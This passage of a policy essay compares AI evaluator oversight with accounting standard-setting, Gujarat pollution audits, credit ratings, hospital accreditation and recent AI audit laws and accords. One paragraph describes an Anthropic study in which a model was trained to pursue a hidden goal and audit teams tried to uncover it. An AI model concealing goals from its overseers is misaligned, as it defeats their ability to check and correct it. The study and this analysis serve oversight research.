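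Groups that send more comment letters do not necessarily get more of what they want. Kabir found that the international board often changed its proposals after comments, but that, with a few exceptions, no group had unduly influenced it. He saw no evidence that any single group had systematically captured the process, and noted that Ramanna reached a similar conclusion about FASB in 2015. Ramanna's conclusion carries some weight because he had also produced some of the most critical evidence about FASB.

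But a final standard may match a letter for innocent reasons. Companies know things that the board does not, such as whether their records contain the data a new rule would need. If 80 companies say that a requirement is unworkable and the board removes it, they may have pressured the board, or they may have been right. In May 2010, for example, FASB proposed recording most bank loans at fair value. Banks objected strongly, and the board dropped the idea in January 2011. A study that matched letters to outcomes would count this as a win for the banks, yet many investors had also told FASB that they disliked the proposal.

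The method can also miss influence. Companies can talk to the board before it publishes a draft, and if they succeed, the draft already contains what they wanted and their letters support it. The board may also avoid a subject because it expects Congress to object. Bischof and colleagues argue that, because FASB anticipates such fights, politics affects its standards considerably more than the public disputes suggest. The method can err in the other direction too, since a board that expects to be bargained down might start with a stricter draft than it wants, which would make the companies' later success look larger than it was.

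Better records would help outsiders tell whether a standard setter changed a standard because it was persuaded or because it was pressured. If an AI standard setter published the reasons and test data behind each change, outsiders could check whether a developer's complaint was correct. For example, if a developer said that a chemistry test wrongly flagged harmless models, the standard setter could run the test on several models known to be harmless and publish the results. Accounting boards rarely have such a direct way to check a claim.

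*The politics of accounting standard-setting* (Gipper, Lombardi and Skinner, 2013) reviews the empirical research on FASB. It concludes that politics clearly sometimes plays a major part in deciding accounting standards, but that researchers still have much to learn about how. This seems fair, because individual disputes show that political pressure can work, but the statistical studies cannot establish how often it does.

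### Standards that companies failed to stop

FASB has adopted several standards that a captured board would not have. In 1990, it required companies to record the cost of health care they had promised to retired workers. Most companies had counted only the bills they paid each year, and many opposed the change. General Motors took a charge of about $20.8 billion in 1992 as a result. As a concession, the board let companies spread the initial cost over as long as 20 years, but they still had to record it.

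In 1998, FASB required companies to report derivatives, such as contracts that pay out when interest rates change, at fair value. Banks objected, and so did Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. FASB also went against what many companies wanted when it abolished pooling and when it issued its 2004 standard on options. These cases are strong evidence that FASB doesn't simply do what industry asks.

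Investors are one reason the board can resist. Professional investors lose money if they buy shares because of inflated profits, so many want strict accounts and an independent body to write the rules. In October 2008, the Council of Institutional Investors and the CFA Institute, which represents financial analysts, joined an auditors' group in opposing the suspension of fair value accounting. The SEC did not suspend it. The investors' support did not prevent the changes of April 2009, but the banks would probably have got more without it.

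Investors do not always favor accurate accounts. Existing shareholders may benefit from flattering accounts until they sell. But some lenders and potential buyers always stand to lose from the same accounts, and many of them are rich and well organized.

### Who would want accurate AI tests?

An AI standard setter would need similar allies. The public has the most to lose from a dangerous model, but nobody knows in advance whom an accident will harm. Each person also bears only a tiny share of the risk and has little reason to study a draft standard on sampling methods.

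**Insurers'** interests are closest to those of investors, because insurers pay when something goes wrong. Car insurers set an encouraging precedent by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results. In 2012, it introduced a test for collisions that hit only a front corner of the car. Only three of the first eleven luxury models it tested were rated acceptable or good, and carmakers changed their designs.

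Car insurers see enough accidents each year to learn whether a test predicts injuries, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Insurers also have no financial stake in losses above their policy limits. If a model could cause $50 billion in damage and the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer bears at most 1 percent of the loss. Insurers can also exclude AI losses altogether, as several in the US sought permission to do in late 2025. They are therefore more likely to support good tests for common failures, such as an AI agent sending money to the wrong account, than for rare disasters.

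Large customers can demand test results before they sign a contract, but they may push harder for tests of reliability than for tests of dangerous capabilities. A hospital or bank would want to know how often a model makes mistakes, leaks data or follows malicious instructions. It has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a toxin, because that harm would mostly fall on others. Some customers would prefer looser safeguards, since a cautious model may refuse legitimate requests from their chemists.

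Governments have the strongest interest in preventing a catastrophe, because they would have to deal with the consequences whoever caused it. They also have classified knowledge about weapons, and can buy models and test them. But they want their own AI companies to beat foreign rivals, and the White House's refusal to release its testing framework shows that a government may also want to control what the public learns about the results. A defense agency could be a demanding reviewer of a draft test, but an AI board should not count on support from the government as a whole.

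Developers may support testing too. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan for mandatory outside safety reviews. A company that has invested in safety could gain if tests exposed careless rivals, and a large company can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a small one. This support helps get a law passed, but the goodwill dispute suggests waiting for the details before relying on it. Most companies stopped defending pooling once they had an impairment test they could accept, and a developer could similarly welcome audits while arguing for an easy standard.

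Evaluators would gain from more testing, though not necessarily from harder tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the White House's AI accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She has a stake in the answer because she runs a firm that sells AI assurance. Financial auditors have a reason to want reliable rules because investors can sue them over bad accounts. AI evaluation does not yet have a profession that faces similar liability. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, describes a state law that requires audits of AI developers even though no profession exists to perform them.

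None of these groups matches investors in accounting, and the gap is widest for the rare, severe harms that make people want safety tests. The accounting scandals helped FASB win on stock options by making the harm from weak rules obvious, but waiting for an AI disaster to do the same would be a bad plan. Legislators could create some of the missing interest by making developers liable for serious harm. Shareholders and lenders would then want to know whether a model was dangerous before it was released, at least if the damage would not bankrupt the company. For larger harms, an AI board would need public money for specialists to find weaknesses in its draft tests and argue for stricter ones.

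## Choosing and paying the evaluators

A strict evaluation standard achieves little if a developer can hire an evaluator who applies it loosely. Even a detailed standard leaves some decisions to the evaluator, such as whether a half-useful answer about a toxin counts as a failure. An evaluator whom the developer chose and pays will want to be hired again, and so has a reason to make these decisions in the developer's favor. Nobody has measured how much this incentive distorts AI evaluations, but researchers have studied it in pollution audits, bond ratings and hospital inspections.

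### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many industrial plants there had been required to submit a yearly pollution audit from a private auditor they chose and paid. The state's pollution regulator certified the auditors and required them to employ qualified staff. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

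The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, went into a treatment group, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The treatment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool, at a flat rate meant to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- A separate technical team re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings.
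- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had agreed with the re-checks.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a number that would pass. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80 percent less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not.

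Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more honestly on the plants under the new arrangement. Their skills and equipment were the same in both groups, so the false reports came mainly from the incentives.

When the researchers measured emissions afterwards, the treatment plants' were also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that drop would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

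Every plant in the treatment group got all of the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the re-checks or the bonus. A government that adopted only the central pool might see much less improvement. The fee could also have mattered, since an auditor who cannot afford to take measurements has little choice but to invent them.

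More testing may not be enough without better incentives and good targeting. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes another Gujarat experiment, which doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the inspectors chose themselves. For AI, this suggests assigning evaluators at random but letting the regulator decide which models to examine more closely.

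### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies originally made their money by selling their publications to investors. In the early 1970s, they began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses this delay to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

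The study does not show which agency's ratings were more accurate before 1974, and S&P could have been too harsh. But the ratings changed after the payer changed, and the pattern across bonds is hard to explain any other way.

Competition among credit rating agencies that issuers pay seems to make the problem worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings from Moody's and S&P went up and became worse at predicting defaults. One likely reason is that agencies protect their reputations to earn future profits, and competition reduces those profits.

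A competitor with different customers had the opposite effect. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014), Han Xia found that S&P's ratings of companies responded more to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began rating the same companies. This suggests that a government could improve the work of commercial AI evaluators by paying for a second opinion on some of the same models.

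After the 2008 crisis, Congress came close to adopting something like the Gujarat arrangement for credit ratings. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board under the SEC that would choose which agency gave a complex security its first rating. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and never set up the board, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies. AI developers would probably resist assigned evaluators in a similar way, and a legislature that wants assignment should require it in the first statute instead of leaving the decision for later.

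### Hospital accreditation

Medicare, the US health program for older people, pays hospitals only if they meet federal health and safety conditions. A hospital can show this by passing an inspection by the government or by a private accreditor that the hospital pays and the government accepts. Congress gave the largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, this role in the 1965 law that created Medicare.

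The government checks the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals soon after the private inspection. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (Government Accountability Office, 2004) examined 500 of these visits. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems in 123 of them (78 percent). Many of the missed deficiencies concerned buildings and fire safety, so medical care was not necessarily dangerous in all 123 hospitals. Differences between the two kinds of inspection may explain some of the difference in findings.

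At the time, the Medicare agency could do little with this information, because the law did not let it withdraw the Joint Commission's status. Congress removed that protection in 2008.

Later evidence is more favorable to the accreditors. Lam and colleagues compared about 4,400 hospitals in *Association Between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (2018). Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at privately accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at hospitals that state inspectors reviewed, a difference that could be due to chance. Death rates after surgery were about the same. The study is observational, so it cannot show how either group would have done under the other kind of inspection. It provides no sign that private accreditation harmed patients and little evidence that accreditation identified better hospitals.

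In the hospital system, state inspectors repeated part of the accreditor's work, so the government could count what the accreditor had missed. Most AI audit proposals don't include this kind of repeat inspection.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which AI companies would have to hire a licensed private regulator. These regulators would have a much larger role than the auditors had in Gujarat. To get a license, a private regulator would have to show that its methods could achieve an outcome the government had set, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. It would then write detailed rules for its clients and check that they followed them.

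Private regulators are attractive mainly because they would have a reason to invent better methods. A regulator that found a cheaper way to test a model for dangerous chemistry skills could charge less and win clients. A government agency with a fixed budget has much less incentive to look for cheaper methods.

English legal services already work a little like this. Some firms that handle property sales can choose between two regulators, and a public body, the Legal Services Board, oversees both. A bad property sale usually produces a complaint, so the board has some evidence of how well each regulator performs. But if AI catastrophes are rare, a lenient private regulator could have a perfect record for years. The government could then judge it only by its methods, which requires the kind of technical judgment that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

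In a regulatory market, each private regulator also writes the evaluation standards it tests systems against. If five regulators use five different tests, the models they approve are hard to compare. A client can also choose the regulator whose tests it expects to pass, which it could not do if a single standard setter wrote the tests for everyone.

### How California's SB 813 changed

California came close to adopting a strong form of this model in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes that April's version of the bill, under which the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone, its certificate would have been a defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

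The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The attorney general's main response would have been to revoke the certifier's designation.

The bill's controls on the certifiers were weak. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one applicant and could not have changed an applicant's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a few organizations were likely to qualify and that it was one of them.

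The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. The bill's liability defense would have increased that temptation by making an easy certificate worth a great deal of money to a developer. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to weaken the defense to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence.

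By the following summer, the bill had a different purpose. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a seven-member state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and a more demanding set in which the independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have specialized. This version had a public standard setter and private evaluators, but amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its standards.

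Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, which appears on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set up a system for designating IVOs. In deciding who qualifies, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment;
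- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it.

An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must cover false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature.

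Using an IVO is voluntary, so a developer can release a model without hiring one. Failing to follow a standard does not by itself make the developer liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Under the 2025 bill, a certificate would have blocked most lawsuits.

The payment rule deals with only part of the problem. Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million a year and expects a satisfied client to stay for five years. A harsh report in the first year could cost it $8 million in later fees, even though the contract does not link payment to the result. Rating agencies became more generous to issuers without any such link. The act directs the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment, so the agency could also limit how often a developer may change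 its evaluator.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods and disclose changes in its governance, funding or application. It does not have to include what the IVO found or how many of its clients passed, so an IVO could approve every model it examined without having to report it. If the agency designated the first IVO on the last permitted day, the first report would not be due until 2029.

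### A registry, and a dispute about qualifications

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry covers AI auditors in general, while IVO designation is for those that have shown expertise in assessing risk.

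The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued in an August letter opposing SB 813 that the designation would be too easy to get. It pointed out that the bill did not require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognized scheme, or independent validation of their methods. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and metrics, and the agency decides how to judge them. Customers and courts could then treat two designated evaluators as equals even if one was far better than the other.

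The objection is fair but incomplete. The agency could fix much of the problem by 2028, since the act lets it add criteria and tells it to draw on existing audit standards. But the Business Software Alliance also welcomed the removal of the state's own standards, which would have given everyone a common test. It prefers international standards from bodies such as SC 42, along with risk management programs and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves. The Gujarat results give reason to doubt that qualifications would be enough. The auditors there had certificates and qualified staff but still filed false reports when the plants chose and paid them.

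Another concern in the letter was that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice. If courts treat an audit as evidence of care, a developer without one may look careless. Supporters of auditing might welcome this pressure, but it would also bring business to whichever IVO was easiest to satisfy.

### Audits that developers must buy

Illinois went further than California. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have substantially complied with the law.

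The terms of the audit are fairly strong, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes them. Auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need. Their report must explain any significant departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The state attorney general and emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer publishes a summary.

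The audit's weak point is its criteria. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial audits and cover matters like evidence and documentation, but they do not specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The developer also writes the risk plan that the auditor checks it against, so a careful auditor could correctly report that the developer had followed a poor plan.

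The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would give auditors a broader task. A federal center would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and discipline those that broke the rules. Twice a year, each large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess both whether its risk plan was adequate and whether it followed the plan. The center would receive the results and publish reports on the combined findings, and it could refer problems to the attorney general. Developers would still choose their own IVO, but the center could compare many audits and notice if an IVO never found anything wrong.

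### The White House accord

The federal government has so far settled for promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord asks each company for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The first is a set of internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models, and the second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

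The accord creates no legal duty, although it says that legislation may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives "police yourselves" as one of the accord's basic terms.

The companies have since agreed to deadlines of December 31, 2026 for hiring an external auditor and January 31, 2027 for having minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

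The accord does not say who is qualified to be an auditor or what independence requires. Desai points out that a firm could assess controls it had helped design, and that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm would gain from stricter rules, but both problems follow from the accord's wording.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the question of independence. In September, Anthropic named the consulting company as the first evaluator to work inside its offices, with access similar to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it said that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged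 that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code (Stanciuc), and it helps other businesses adopt AI. A damaging report on Claude could be awkward for Accenture's staff and clients. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears to fail this condition.

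Accounting firms have faced a similar conflict of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. California's act contains no such ban, though the agency could adopt one.

In October, Anthropic added a second evaluator with similar access. The nonprofit METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Having two evaluators helps because different findings would suggest that one had been too lenient or had missed something. But Anthropic chose both and can presumably end either arrangement.

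| Scheme | Must the developer hire an evaluator? | What the evaluator checks | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Risks, by methods the IVO proposes | The act does not require an IVO to publish them |
| Illinois law | Yes, every year | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own plan | State officials; the public gets a summary |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | Compliance, and whether the plan is adequate | A federal center, which publishes combined findings |
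| White House accord | By voluntary promise | Whether internal controls work | A committee of the developer's board |

In all four schemes, the developer picks the evaluator. None includes the random assignment, pooled payment and routine re-checks that Gujarat tested.

### Competition without leniency

Competition among evaluators can lower prices and improve methods, but the customers are the companies being tested, and some will care more about getting an easy pass. Car inspections in New York State illustrate this risk. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

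New York limited what garages could charge for the test, so they had less room to compete on price and more reason to compete by being lenient. A government that fixes evaluators' fees but lets developers choose their evaluators might therefore make evaluators more lenient. Gujarat's flat fee did not have this effect, because the plants could not choose their auditors.

Giving one evaluator a monopoly would not ensure good work either. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, faced little pressure from competitors or the government for decades, and it missed most of the problems that state inspectors found. Someone other than the company being tested should be able to replace evaluators whose work is poor.

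One solution is a clearinghouse between developers and evaluators. Developers would pay into it, and it would assign evaluators, pay them and keep some of the money for re-checks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Anthropic's own June 2026 policy proposal calls for pooled or government funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. Evaluators could still compete on methods and price for a place on the clearinghouse's list.

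Copying Gujarat's random assignment would be harder in AI. The experiment had hundreds of plants and many auditors, but only six AI developers signed the accord, and few organizations can test their models well. An evaluator that specializes in biology cannot replace one that specializes in hacking, so the clearinghouse would have to draw from a short list for each risk. With three qualified evaluators and a new draw each year, a developer would get the same evaluator as the year before a third of the time. These repeats are acceptable as long as the developer cannot influence the draw.

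Changing evaluators every year would waste what they learn about a developer's systems. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer could neither shorten nor renew, would give them time to learn without giving them a reason to please the developer. An evaluator's staff might still hope for a job at the developer, so they would also need a waiting period before taking one.

Developers can reasonably object that an assigned evaluator with poor security could leak an unreleased model or the details of a dangerous test. A developer should be able to reject an evaluator over a specific security problem or conflict of interest, but the clearinghouse should decide whether the reason is good enough. Otherwise developers could use objections to choose their own evaluators.

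Re-checks are easier to adopt if each evaluation produces many separate results. Suppose an evaluator falsifies ten results and the clearinghouse has a 20 percent chance of re-checking each one. The chance of re-checking at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If the evaluator distorts only one important result, the chance falls to 20 percent. The clearinghouse should therefore always re-check the results that decide whether a developer may release a model, and sample the rest.

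A re-check is also harder to interpret in AI than in pollution control. Two teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest evaluators can get different results from the same model because one found a better prompt. Without a detailed evaluation standard, a lenient evaluator can therefore attribute almost any favorable result to its choice of method. Such a standard narrows the range of results honest evaluators can get, which makes it easier to tell leniency from ordinary disagreement.

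A clearinghouse could also test evaluators by giving them a model with a known flaw. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. A clearinghouse could repeat such tests with different flaws, record which evaluators find them, and send more work to the best ones. The tests would also show how much access an evaluator needs for a clean report to be meaningful.

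## What government keeps: override, appeal and constitutional limits

Re-checks can expose a lenient evaluator, but they don't help if the standard itself is bad. A government that recognizes a private standard setter therefore needs a way to overrule it. The United States has little choice, because courts generally let a private body write binding rules only if a public agency stays in charge. This requirement makes it hard to free an AI standard setter from political control, since the official who can overrule it will usually answer to the president.

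### When the SEC overruled FASB

The SEC can reject a FASB standard or write its own. In more than fifty years, it appears to have rejected a finished standard outright only once, in a dispute over oil exploration.

Suppose a company drills ten wells at $5 million each and finds oil in two. Under the "successful efforts" method, it immediately deducts from profit the $40 million it spent on the eight dry wells. Under the "full cost" method, it treats the whole $50 million as the cost of finding the oil and spreads it over the years in which the two good wells produce. Many smaller exploration companies used full cost, which made their early profits look better. In December 1977, FASB required every company to use successful efforts.

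The smaller companies argued that lower profits would make it harder to raise money for drilling, and other parts of the government worried about competition in the oil industry. After hearings, the SEC announced in August 1978 that companies could keep using either method. It also tried to develop a third method, which would have counted newly discovered oil as income, but gave up in 1981 because estimates of underground reserves were too unreliable. Oil companies can still choose between the two original methods.

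The SEC found it much easier to reject FASB's standard than to write a better one. An AI regulator could have the same trouble. If it rejected a flawed test without a replacement, each developer would go back to its own test, and the public might be worse off.

SEC staff can also issue accounting guidance without going through FASB. This kind of override is quick, but it may last only until the next election. In March 2022, staff told companies holding customers' cryptocurrency to record a matching liability on their own balance sheets. Banks objected, and in 2024 Congress voted to cancel the guidance, but President Biden vetoed the resolution. The SEC withdrew the guidance in January 2025, days after the administration changed.

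The SEC's influence is greater than one rejection suggests. FASB knows that the SEC can overrule it, and it gave way on stock options in 1994 after the SEC's chairman urged it to.

### Objections and common specifications in the EU

The European Commission can refuse to cite a harmonised standard, and it can reconsider a citation it has already made. Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament may lodge a formal objection if it believes a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then consults national representatives and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Companies and consumer groups cannot lodge an objection themselves.

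A restriction lets the Commission withdraw legal effect from one clause of a standard and keep the rest. In January 2015, following an objection from Germany, it restricted its citation of a standard for diggers and other earth-moving machines. Manufacturers could no longer rely on the clause about how well the driver can see, but the rest of the standard kept its legal effect. The Commission could, for example, exclude a weak rule on elicitation from an AI standard and keep the rules on logs and sample size.

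If no suitable standard exists, the Commission can write common specifications, which give companies the same presumption of conformity as a standard would. Article 41 of the AI Act, in its 2024 wording, sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard and not received a satisfactory one, because the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline, ignored part of the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, no standard covering the requirement may be cited in the Official Journal already, and it must be the case that none is expected to be cited there within a reasonable time.

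CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline for most of the AI standards, so the Commission could probably meet the first condition for those. But the second condition gives the standards bodies some protection, because they can argue that a late draft is nearly finished. The Commission must also repeal a common specification once it cites a standard on the same subject. For general-purpose models, the Commission must request a standard before it can use Article 41, and it had not done so as of October 2026.

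The Commission has used this power in medicine to write something very close to an evaluation standard. Under its 2022 specifications for high-risk diagnostic tests, for example, the manufacturer of an HIV screening kit must test it on at least 400 samples positive for HIV-1, the most common type of the virus, and the kit must detect every one. The manufacturer must also test the kit on at least 5,000 blood donations, and it must correctly clear at least 99.5 percent of the uninfected ones. By the 3/*n* rule, 400 detections without a miss limit the rate of missed infections to about 0.75 percent.

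A public authority can write detailed tests when the science is settled. Laboratories know what an HIV infection is and can confirm it by other means. Nobody has a comparable set of AI models known to be dangerous or harmless, so the Commission would find it much harder to write common specifications for dangerous capabilities.

### Private rulemaking and the US Constitution

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, which American courts developed, Congress may give a private body a role in regulation only if the body remains subordinate to a public agency.

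The rule goes back to two cases about coal. A 1935 law let the largest coal producers, with the agreement of a majority of miners, set hours and wages for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave companies power over competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs. Congress then passed a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

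Lower courts have recently disagreed about how much control a government agency needs over a private standard setter. In 2020, Congress authorized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve the rules, but it could check only whether they were consistent with the statute. In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional because the FTC could not reject a rule on policy grounds. Within six weeks, Congress amended the law so that the FTC could change the authority's rules or add to them.

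After the amendment, the courts accepted the law's rulemaking provisions but split on enforcement. The Sixth Circuit upheld the whole amended law in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit refused to block it in 2024. The Fifth Circuit also accepted the rulemaking provisions, but held in July 2024 that the authority could not investigate and punish people with so little supervision from the FTC. In June 2025, the Supreme Court sent the horseracing cases back to the appeals courts to reconsider.

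The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* is helpful to anyone designing an AI board. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers. A private nonprofit runs the fund and estimates how much it will need each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate that companies pay. The Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three because the FCC keeps the final decision. Under the FCC's rules, the estimates count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days.

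This suggests that an AI regulator could let changes to a technical annex take effect unless it objected within a fixed period. But deciding how to test a model involves more policy choices than forecasting a fund's costs, so a court might want evidence that the regulator had reviewed the changes. The horseracing cases also suggest that the regulator should be able to reject a change because it is a bad idea, even if the statute allows the change.

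FASB probably meets these requirements. The SEC does not approve each standard, but it can reject or replace any of them for its own reasons. The oil dispute is evidence that the SEC has this power in practice.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned a much harsher power, expulsion. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage firm, to stop certain practices. It later accused Alpine of violating the order thousands of times and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. A broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the decision.

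In November 2024, the appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA could not constitutionally expel it before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had completed its review or the time for seeking review had run out, but let the proceeding continue. The ruling came at an early stage and did not settle whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge.

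*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers get their posts. FINRA enforces federal law, but neither the president nor any other public official appoints its staff. Morgan concludes that a FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional too. He works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

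The court in *Alpine* did not decide this question, because Alpine had not shown that the alleged violation would cause it irreparable harm. If courts accepted Morgan's argument, any private AI body that can investigate and punish would be at risk. A FASB-style board would be at less risk because FASB cannot inspect or fine companies, though Morgan also objects to private bodies that write binding rules.

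### From writing a test to blocking a model

A body that publishes a voluntary test does not exercise government power, so these doctrines barely apply to it. Developers can ignore the test, and customers can decide what the results are worth. The legal risk rises once a law requires the test, and rises further if the private body can demand documents, impose a fine or keep a model off the market.

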